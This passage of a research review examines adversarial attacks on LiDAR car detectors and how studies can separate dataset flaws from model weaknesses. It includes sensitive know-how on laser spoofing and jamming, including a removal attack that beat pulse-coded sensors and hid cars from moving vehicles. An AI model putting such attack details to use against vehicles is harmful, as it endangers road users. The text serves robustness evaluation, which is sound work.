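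Removing and adding points did less damage on CARLA than on KITTI, but moving points did more damage to PointPillars on CARLA. A simulated test can therefore overstate the effect of one attack and understate the effect of another on the same detector.

Removing the same percentage of points can alter scans from one dataset much more than scans from another. Gkillas and colleagues compared each altered scan with the original using the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan. For SECOND, removing 1.5 per cent of the points gave a Chamfer distance 13 times as large on CARLA as on KITTI. The attack probably removed more isolated points in CARLA, which may have been less useful for detecting cars.

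The CARLA data also cover just five minutes of driving in one simulated town (3,000 scans at ten per second), so many of the scans are nearly identical. Gkillas and colleagues report the share of mAP that the detectors kept on CARLA but not the clean mAP. A detector that found few simulated cars in clean scans could still keep most of its score.

Zhang and colleagues compared KITTI with Waymo and found detectors more robust on Waymo. When the attack moved points by up to 10 cm, the voxel-based detector PDV kept 61.61 per cent of its mAP on KITTI and 84.37 per cent on Waymo. They attribute the difference to Waymo's denser point clouds. Chandorkar and colleagues, who used nuScenes and Waymo, concluded instead that dense point clouds make attacks more effective.

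Neither study isolates the effect of density. The Waymo detectors were trained on 158,361 scans, over 40 times as many as the 3,712 KITTI scans Zhang and colleagues used. The Waymo scans also cover a wider range of places and car sizes. Training a detector on 3,712 Waymo scans, and another on Waymo scans thinned to KITTI's density, would show whether the amount of data or the density matters more.

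Zhang and colleagues used 164 points on KITTI and 500 on Waymo for the attack that adds points. As a share of the full scan, the Waymo attack is about twice as large. But KITTI detectors usually process only the roughly 19,000 points in the camera's field of view, and 164 is a larger share of those than 500 is of a Waymo scan. Which attack counts as stronger therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the number of added points, their share of the recorded scan, or their share of the detector's input.

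The detectors' rankings changed less between datasets than the percentages did. Zhang and colleagues found similar rankings on KITTI and Waymo when the attack moved points, and they take this as evidence that robustness depends strongly on design.

### Attacks computed on Waymo models

Zhang and colleagues also computed point movements on Waymo-trained models and applied them to KITTI-trained detectors. This tests whether an attacker who lacks the target's training data can still do damage. The detectors kept these percentages of their clean mAP on KITTI:

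| KITTI-trained detector | Attack computed on the detector itself | Attack computed on Waymo-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 90.69 |
| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 40.60 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 37.07 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 78.12 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 66.34 |
| SECOND | 70.80 | 84.03 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 64.10 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.24 | 54.62 |
| Average | 47.29 | 64.45 |

On average, the attack from Waymo models did about two thirds as much damage. It did almost none against PointPillars, so that model's near-total failure under direct attack seems to depend on what it learned from KITTI.

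The attack from Waymo models did more damage to Part-A² and Voxel R-CNN than the direct attack did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two detectors have inherent weaknesses that an attack from unrelated data can exploit. A simpler explanation is that the direct attack is weak. They had already found that it works poorly on voxel-based detectors, and movements computed on KITTI-trained PointRCNN also did more damage to both detectors than the direct attack did.

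The source models may also have weakened the attack. A Waymo-trained detector does badly on KITTI before any attack, partly because the cars there are smaller, so attacks built on it may not use the movements that would hurt a detector that works. Random movements of the same size would provide a baseline. If they also lower PointPillars' mAP by about 9 per cent, nothing specific to the attack transferred.

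### Reflection strength

Most LiDAR datasets store a reflection strength, or intensity, for each point, and many detectors use it. The value depends on the surface and its angle, and on the sensor's wavelength, distance correction and manufacturer-chosen scale. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine sensors with wavelengths from 860 to 905 nanometres, and the same paint can reflect different amounts of light across that range. KITTI stores intensity from 0 to 1 and nuScenes from 0 to 255, so a KITTI-trained detector that receives raw nuScenes data gets values up to 255 times the maximum in its training data.

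Intensity can be a useful clue within one dataset. Number plates and rear reflectors send a lot of light back to the sensor, so a small bright patch often belongs to a vehicle. With another sensor, the same patch may have an intensity that the detector associates with something else. A detector that relies on intensity may then do worse than one that never used it.

Detectors that use intensity complicate attacks that change only the positions of points, because each added point also needs an intensity value. Zhang et al. and Gkillas et al. both define added points by their coordinates alone. A copied intensity value makes the point blend in, while a zero makes it look like a very dark surface.

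Cheng and colleagues set every intensity to zero in their rooftop tests, which can add to the measured loss. Scoring the unattacked scans with zero intensities too would show how much this adds.

Simulated injection attacks can have the opposite problem if they give false points realistic intensities. In real attacks, the false points come from an external laser, and Sato and colleagues used one strong enough that they could easily tell the false points from the genuine ones. A simulation with realistic intensities can't show whether a detector that uses intensity would reject such a bright fake car or take the brightness as further evidence of a vehicle.

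### What a recorded scan leaves out

A LiDAR's receiver records a signal over time. The sensor picks out peaks in the signal, converts them to distances and discards the rest. Most public driving datasets contain only the resulting points. Waymo keeps up to two returns per pulse, still far less than the full signal.

KITTI and nuScenes don't include the full signal a LiDAR sensor receives, which matters when an attack jams the sensor with laser light. Removing a car's points in a simulation removes all trace of the car, but a real sensor's signal may still contain a weak echo from it even if the sensor reports a different peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses the full signal to rebuild jammed point clouds, so researchers can't test such a defence on either dataset.

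Timing is missing too. In a spoofing attack, an attacker's laser makes the sensor record false distances, and a timing error of Δt puts a false point in the wrong place by

Δd = c × Δt ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 m.

Earlier injection studies assumed that attackers could place about 200 points in a pattern of their choice. Sato and colleagues tested this on real sensors and injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, an older 16-beam model that most earlier studies had used. Individual points were off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans. The earlier simulations therefore underestimated the attack on this sensor. One of them also assumed average errors of 1 m forwards and upwards, which generally made its success rates too low.

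The same simulations overestimated how well the attack works on newer sensors. The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven sensors in the injection test on which an attacker could inject a chosen pattern of points. Many newer sensors randomize the timing of their pulses, and one marks its pulses with a code. Manufacturers added these features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also make it much harder to place false points accurately.

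The shift between scans matters most for detectors that merge several scans, because a false car that jumps by 35 cm from one scan to the next becomes blurred. ATLAS places its copies without such errors, so its high injection rates against multi-scan detectors may not carry over to real spoofing.

Motion correction probably matters less. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m during one 0.1-second rotation of the sensor, and software often corrects the points for this motion. But the sensor sweeps across a false car 15 degrees wide in about 4 milliseconds, and the vehicle moves only 7 cm in that time. Adding the false car after the correction therefore misses little distortion of its shape, though it can shift the whole car slightly.

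### One design, five training sets

Sato and colleagues then simulated these timing errors in a KITTI scene, with a false car at 15 distances up to 14 m. They tested five PointPillars models, each trained on different data. One came from Apollo, an open-source driving system, and had learned from a private dataset. The injection succeeded this often:

| Timing error, as distance | KITTI | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
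|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Standard deviation 1.5 m | 2% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| Standard deviation 7.5 m | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 45 m | 39% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| Up to 58 m | 47% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Up to 191 m | 60% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |

Average success over the five rows with timing errors ranged from 10 per cent for the Apollo model to 100 per cent for the nuScenes model. Across five detector designs trained on KITTI, the averages ranged only from 16 to 34 per cent. The researchers conclude that the training dataset can significantly affect how vulnerable a detector is to spoofing.

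The comparison supports the claim that attack success depends heavily on the trained model, but it doesn't show that the models detected a false car. With errors of up to 191 m, the injected points no longer resemble a car, yet the attack on the model trained on nuScenes was still scored as successful every time. Any predicted box that overlapped the chosen area at all counted as a success. The model was also processing scans from KITTI's sensor, which has twice as many beams as the sensor that recorded its training data, so it may have reported boxes there even without an attack. Running it on the same scene without injected points would show whether it does.

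The KITTI column is also odd, because success falls to zero and then rises as the errors grow. The simulation moves real points to form the false car, so scattering them over a long distance leaves a gap in the scene. Kobayashi and colleagues showed with their shadow attack that KITTI-trained PointPillars sometimes detects cars in such gaps. At least some of these "injected" cars may therefore come from missing points.

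The models also came from different software collections, so they may differ in settings as well as training data. The timing errors came from several sensors, but every scan came from KITTI's 64-beam LiDAR. The beams of a VLP-16 are 2 degrees apart, so only about two rows of points would land on a car 20 m away. The success rates in the table, even those in the row without timing errors, don't apply directly to that sensor.

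### Tests on real sensors and moving vehicles

Removal attacks transferred to newer sensors better than injection attacks, since the attacker only has to disrupt the real points, not place false ones accurately. In simulations based on their measurements, Sato and colleagues found that random timing reduced removal success by 35 per cent on average compared with the VLP-16. Pulse coding, however, reduced removal success by 63 per cent and injection success by only 3 per cent, because about 100 points still got past the code, which is often enough to create a false car but too few to hide a real one. In a physical test, their removal attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

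Other groups' physical tests on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 m away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). The removal attack had a success rate of at least 96 per cent until 20 m remained, which they give as the braking distance. Stopping from 60 km/h within 20 m requires hard braking with no delay, so a detector that recovers at that point probably does so too late for the vehicle to stop in time.

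They also developed a new removal attack for sensors with pulse codes. It removed at least 96 per cent of the points in the attacked region, and in the driving tests it succeeded every time until 40 m remained. The protection they had measured two years earlier was therefore specific to the attack they had tested.

Such results are strong evidence of a danger to vehicles, but they are weak evidence about detectors, as are the ATLAS tests that deleted every point on a car.

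The 2025 study also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, another open-source driving system, and the vehicle crashed into a mock car. For safety, Sato and colleagues ran the removal part of this test at 5 km/h and at night. The tests show separately that the attack works on a sensor moving at 60 km/h and that a missed object can make the driving system crash, but none included a crash at 60 km/h. The project page shows runs without the attack for comparison.

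When the test sensor differs from the training sensor, researchers also need to run the detector without the attack. PV-RCNN trained on KITTI usually scores around 84 AP on cars, but Eskandar and colleagues measured less than 58 when they thinned KITTI's scans to 16 beams. It could do even worse on a real 16-beam sensor with different intensities and a different mounting height. If a researcher aims a laser at that sensor and the detector reports no car, it might have missed the car without the laser too.

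In the indoor physical test of LiDAttack, Chen and colleagues placed a flowerpot, a box or a 3D-printed adversarial object beside the target, each at most 20 cm across. The detectors misidentified the target in 0 to 15 per cent of tests with the ordinary objects and in 75 to 90 per cent with the adversarial one. Ordinary clutter or a poor match between detector and sensor can't explain a difference that large. However, all the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so each may come from only about 20 tests. The outdoor test used one bicycle 6.7 m from the sensor, and success stayed above 85 per cent only while the distance was between 6.3 and 7.3 m and the viewing angle didn't change.

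## How can a study separate a dataset flaw from a weakness of the model?

A study can separate a dataset flaw from a weakness of the model by changing the training data while keeping the detector's design fixed. Researchers attack the detector, repair the data, retrain the detector and attack it again, running a control perturbation each time. Tu and colleagues came close to this with PIXOR, but they report no control for the retrained detector.

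### Three meanings of a genuine weakness

People who call a weakness "genuine" may mean any of three things:

- **It survives corrected scoring.** The detector still fails when the labels are accurate and the matching rule is sensible.
- **It survives retraining.** The same design still fails after training on data without the flaw.
- **It matters in use.** The failure affects the objects, sensors and roads that the vehicle will actually meet.

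Cases from earlier sections show how these can come apart:

| Failure | Survives corrected scoring? | Survives retraining? | Matters in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector changes its answer from "car" to "van" for a van mislabelled "car" | No | Doesn't apply | No |
| KITTI-trained detector draws boxes too short for American cars | Only if the rule demands a close fit | Mostly not | Yes, in the United States |
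| Rooftop object hides a car from PIXOR | Probably | Mostly not | Yes, because people carry furniture on their roofs |
| Laser removes every point on a car | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an attacker can do it to the vehicle's sensor |

The last row shows that a failure may remain after retraining even when the model's design is not at fault, since no design that uses a single scan could detect a car with no points in that scan.

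### Is a weakness learned from data less real?

The best-known argument that it isn't comes from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label, although people can't see them. For an image x with a label y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

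useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that isn't robust helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

They supported this with two experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In one, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust classifier uses. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks on the original test images far better than one trained on the original data. Because both classifiers were trained with the same method, the difference in robustness came from the data.

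In the other experiment, they changed each training image very slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet a classifier trained on it got 43.7 per cent of the original test images right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing. Only the tiny changes connected the images to their new labels, so those changes must contain information that also helps to classify ordinary images.

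If that is right, a weakness learned from data is perfectly real, and removing bugs from the training process won't make it go away.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that both kinds exist. He built attacks that fooled one classifier 98.6 per cent of the time but fooled a freshly trained copy only 0.8 per cent of the time. The standard attack fooled the copy 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his attacks, the new classifier got 2.5 per cent of the original test images right, because the attacks had exploited quirks of one trained network.

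Nakkiran also gave an example closer to faulty driving data, in which a classifier must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a neural network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. Wrong labels can therefore make a model vulnerable even when the task allows a robust one. KITTI has fewer wrong classes, about 1 to 3 per cent in the audit by Penquitt and colleagues, and we can't infer from this example how much they weaken a LiDAR detector.

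*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised a narrower objection, to a version of the experiment with randomly chosen wrong labels. Robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in that version, because the attack had leaked faint traces of them into the images. This doesn't affect the 43.7 per cent result, because the wrong label there followed from the true one by a fixed rule, so any robust features would have pointed to the wrong answer.

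The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted much of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They claim that some of the weakness comes from useful features, so fixing bugs can't remove all of it. They never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them.

Later work has weakened the claim that non-robust features are useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same features with methods that learn from images without labels. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, non-robust features gave 43 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79 per cent for robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 7 and 78 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts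 that work for one way of learning. They also found that classifiers trained on the "robust" images had limited robustness against a stronger set of attacks, which is a reason to test any repaired dataset with more than one attack.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability inside the network. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and small changes to many of them can add up to a large error in another. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, and only with an indirect measure. They controlled superposition in the toy networks by changing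 how often each feature appeared in the data, so even a cause inside the model can depend on the dataset.

The philosophical question is whether such patterns count as knowledge or as artefacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that they are more than overfitting to one training set, since they help to predict labels for natural images. But the CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a quirk that the builders introduced throughout the collection would appear in both sets and look like a useful feature. The typical size of a KITTI car is useful in this sense, because it predicts boxes well on KITTI's own test scans but badly on Waymo's. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead calls a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong it is.

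A weakness learned from data is no less dangerous, but its origin affects how to fix it and whether another detector trained on the same data would share it.

### Measuring the excess

The following procedure tests where a weakness comes from:

1. Fix the list of target objects and the scoring rules before running any attack. Correct the labels of these objects, and record each one's class, distance and number of points in the clean scan.
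2. Run the detector on every object in three versions of the scan (clean, control and attacked) with the same confidence threshold.
3. Compute the excess success, defined below.
4. Do this separately for each class and distance range, then reweight the results to a common mix.
5. Retrain the same design on repaired data, optimise the attack again for the new detector, and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Train and test on at least one other dataset.

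Fixing the targets first stops researchers from dropping objects on which the attack happened to fail. The excess success is

excess = P(missed under attack | found clean) − P(missed under control | found clean)

where the bar means "given that". The first term is the conditional success rate, and the second is the share of the same objects that the control hides. Subtracting it removes failures that any similar change would cause, including those of cars whose boxes only just met the threshold in the clean scan. The excess can be negative, as it was when a plain sphere did more damage to PV-RCNN than an optimised object.

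A study must optimise the attack again in step 5, because retraining alone can make the old attack fail. The success rate of Nakkiran's attacks fell from 98.6 to 0.8 per cent when he retrained the same network from scratch on the same data. If he had also corrected some labels before retraining, the correction would have appeared to stop nearly all the attacks. For the same reason, a study should retrain a second detector on the unrepaired data for the same number of training steps and compare it with the detector trained on the repaired data.

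### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector finds 1,000 cars in clean scans, both before and after a repair that adds cars with loaded roofs to its training data. The attack puts an optimised object on each roof, and the control puts a plain one there:

| | Before repair | After repair | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed under attack | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Missed under control | 35% | 10% | −25 |
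| Excess | 25 points | 20 points | −5 |

The fall from 60 to 30 per cent supports the claim that the repair made the detector safer against this attack. The control's fall from 35 to 10 per cent suggests that the repair helped because the original training data had few examples of cars with anything on the roof. Optimisation wasn't needed for 35 of the original 60 percentage points of success.

The excess fell by only 5 points, so the repair did much less to reduce failures that depend on optimising the object. The remaining 20 points could come from the detector's design, the training method, or a gap that the repair didn't fill. Plain boxes on roofs, for instance, may not prepare a detector for jagged shapes.

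Because each car has a result for every version of the scan, we can also count which cars failed under which change. Suppose the results before the repair were:

| | Missed under attack | Found under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed under control | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| Found under control | 270 | 380 | 650 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The excess is (270 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 25 points. Of the 650 cars that the detector found despite the plain control object, the optimised object hid 270, or 42 per cent. If it hides 210 of the 900 cars found despite the control after the repair, that share drops to 23 per cent. By this measure, the repair removes almost half of the effect of optimisation, while the excess falls by only a fifth. The measures differ because a control that already hides many cars leaves fewer for the optimised object to hide. A study should report the full table so that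 readers can compute either measure.

### Crossing training and test data

Researchers need to know what is wrong with a dataset to repair it, but a crossed design can reveal a dataset effect even if they don't. They train one copy of a detector on dataset A and another on dataset B, then run the clean, control and attacked tests for both copies on both datasets.

If the version trained on A has the higher excess on both test sets, the weakness probably comes from what it learned from A. If both versions have a higher excess on test set B, the more likely cause is B's targets, sensor or scoring. A high excess in all four combinations of training and test set fits a weakness of the architecture, though both datasets could have the same gap. Adding a second architecture would show whether the weakness depends on the architecture.

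The difficulty is that detectors often do badly on another dataset before any attack. Eskandar and colleagues trained SECOND on Waymo cars and tried two ways of helping it with cars of other sizes:

| Version of SECOND | AP on Waymo | AP on KITTI | AP on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.42 | 16.41 | 18.69 |
| Trained on randomly resized cars | 49.01 | 41.91 | 14.09 |
| Standard, with template box adjusted for the test set | – | 66.81 | 21.31 |

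An attack study on the standard version would have few KITTI cars left to attack, and many of their boxes would barely meet the IoU threshold. Random resizing helped on KITTI but lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, so a repair for one test set can introduce a flaw on another.

Adjusting the template box worked better and needed no retraining, which again suggests that most of the loss on KITTI came from box sizes. The measured gain is an optimistic estimate, because Eskandar and colleagues chose the template using KITTI's validation labels. An attack study should choose it using separate scenes. The best template was also always smaller than the one used in training, even when the cars in the new dataset were larger, so matching the average car size doesn't fully explain the gain.

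The two directions of a crossed test can give different results. Eskandar and colleagues found that detectors trained on 64-beam scans did much worse on 16-beam scans, while detectors trained on 16-beam scans improved when tested on 64-beam ones. Researchers who test only one direction could mistake a general problem with sparse scans for a flaw in one training set.

### Comparing the same cars

The conditional rate can cover different targets before and after a detector is repaired, just as it can for two different detectors. Suppose the original detector finds 800 cars, and the repaired one finds those plus 100 long pickups. The attack hides 30 per cent of the 800 and 60 per cent of the pickups from the repaired detector. The pickups raise its overall rate to 33 per cent, which makes the repair look less effective even though the detector now finds more vehicles. As with two detectors,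 the study should compare rates on the 800 cars that both versions found and report the pickups separately.

A repair can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Evening out car sizes in training barely reduced accuracy on clean KITTI scans, but Lu and Radha report that it lowered SECOND's recall on nuScenes from 37.7 to 30.8 per cent under their mildest size attack. If a repaired detector finds only easy cars, the attack's conditional success rate may fall even though the detector misses more cars in total. A study can detect this by measuring clean recall and the total number of cars found under attack.

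The control must match the attack in size and position, or the excess will include the effect of the mismatch. Cheng and colleagues varied the size of a plain sphere on the roof and found that, of three detectors, PointPillars was the most sensitive to size and PointRCNN the least. A control that is too small would therefore inflate the excess much more for PointPillars than for PointRCNN, and could change which detector looks weaker. Averaging over several random controls avoids relying on one that happens to be harmless.

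### Counting drives instead of frames

Scans from the same drive aren't independent, so a study needs many drives as well as many scans.

If each drive contributes m results, and results from the same drive have a correlation of r, then N results are worth roughly

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 1,000 cars in the worked example came from 20 drives, with 50 cars each and a correlation of 0.2 within each drive, they would provide only about as much information as 93 independent cars. The 30-point fall in the success rate would still be clear, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The 5-point fall in the excess would have a margin of about 13 points and could easily be zero. With 1,000 independent cars, that margin would be about 4 points. These figures treat the tests before and after the repair as independent, but both tests use the same cars, so the real margins should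 be somewhat smaller.

Resampling by drive avoids having to guess the correlation. The researchers draw 20 drives at random, allowing repeats, and keep every car in each drawn drive, along with its clean, control and attacked results. They then recompute the excess before and after the repair. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed values gives the range of uncertainty. This range doesn't cover chance differences between training runs, so the researchers also need to repeat the retraining several times.

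### Grading the perturbation instead

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, take another approach. They argue that when a detector fails under an optimised attack, we can't tell whether the detector is weak or the attack is strong. They therefore test detectors on a ladder of changes that mostly need no optimisation:

| Level | Change to each detected object |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
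| 1 | Move random points in random directions |
| 2 | Move random points towards the object's centre |
| 3 | Move the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or delete points at random |
| 5 | Add or delete points in the outer parts |
| 6 | Any optimised attack |

The study tested six KITTI-trained detectors at perturbation levels 0 to 5, changing 25 or 50 per cent of each object's points. Level 1 had little effect. With half of the points changed, level 2 reduced mAP to around 75 per cent of its clean value, and level 5 reduced it to less than half. These changes were not optimised, so an unusually clever attack can't explain the drop.

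With 25 per cent of the points changed, however, several detectors did better at a higher level than at a lower one. Levels 1 and 2 also differ in both the direction and the distance that points can move. Level 1 moves a point by at most 1 per cent of the box's diagonal, about 4.5 cm for an average KITTI car, while level 2 can move it all the way to the centre, up to 50 times as far. The extra damage at level 2 may therefore come from the distance rather than the direction.

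At level 3, the car's visible outline shrinks while its label stays the same size. With an IoU threshold of 0.7, some of the cars counted as missed may have been detected, but with boxes too small to match the label, as in the scaling attacks.

The choice of targets makes it hard to compare detectors. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari perturb whatever each detector reported in the clean scan, so every detector has its own target list. On clean data, 42 to 68 per cent of the reported cars in an average scene matched no label, partly because KITTI labels only what the camera sees. If such a detection disappears, the perturbation can be counted as successful even if no car was there. The fall in mAP is better evidence because it depends on labelled objects.

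Three runs of each test differed by at most 3 per cent, which shows that the random choice of points hardly matters. But all three runs used the same scenes, so the 3 per cent isn't a margin of error for new scenes.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari conclude that developers should improve training, for example with more varied data, before adding complicated defences. This is sensible, but they didn't retrain any detector, so their experiment can't show whether KITTI or the detectors' designs are at fault. They also left out level 6, the optimised attack, so there is no excess to compute. The lower levels would work well as controls for such an attack if they changed the same number of points by the same distances, on labelled cars that all the detectors had found.

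### From pattern to likely cause

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The success rate is high at an IoU threshold of 0.7 and near zero at 0.3 | Boxes of the wrong size or in slightly the wrong place |
| The raw rate is much higher than the conditional rate | Objects that the detector missed without any attack |
| The difference between two datasets disappears after reweighting | A different mix of classes or distances |
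| The control hides almost as many objects as the attack | An unfamiliar input; optimisation adds little |
| Attack and control both hide nearly everything | A change so large that too little of the object is left to detect |
| Repair lowers the control's rate but not the excess | A gap in the training data, plus a separate weakness that the repair didn't reach |
| Repair removes the excess, even after renewed optimisation | An attack that exploited the repaired flaw |
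| The old attack fails after retraining, but a newly optimised one succeeds | An attack fitted to one trained network; the repair did little |
| The excess follows the training set across test sets | Something the detector learned from that dataset |
| The excess follows the test set across training sets | The test set's targets, sensor, labels or scoring |
| One design has a higher excess than another on the same cars, after the same training and with an attack optimised for each | The detector's design |
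| The result changes sign when the study resamples by drive | Too few independent scenes to identify a cause |
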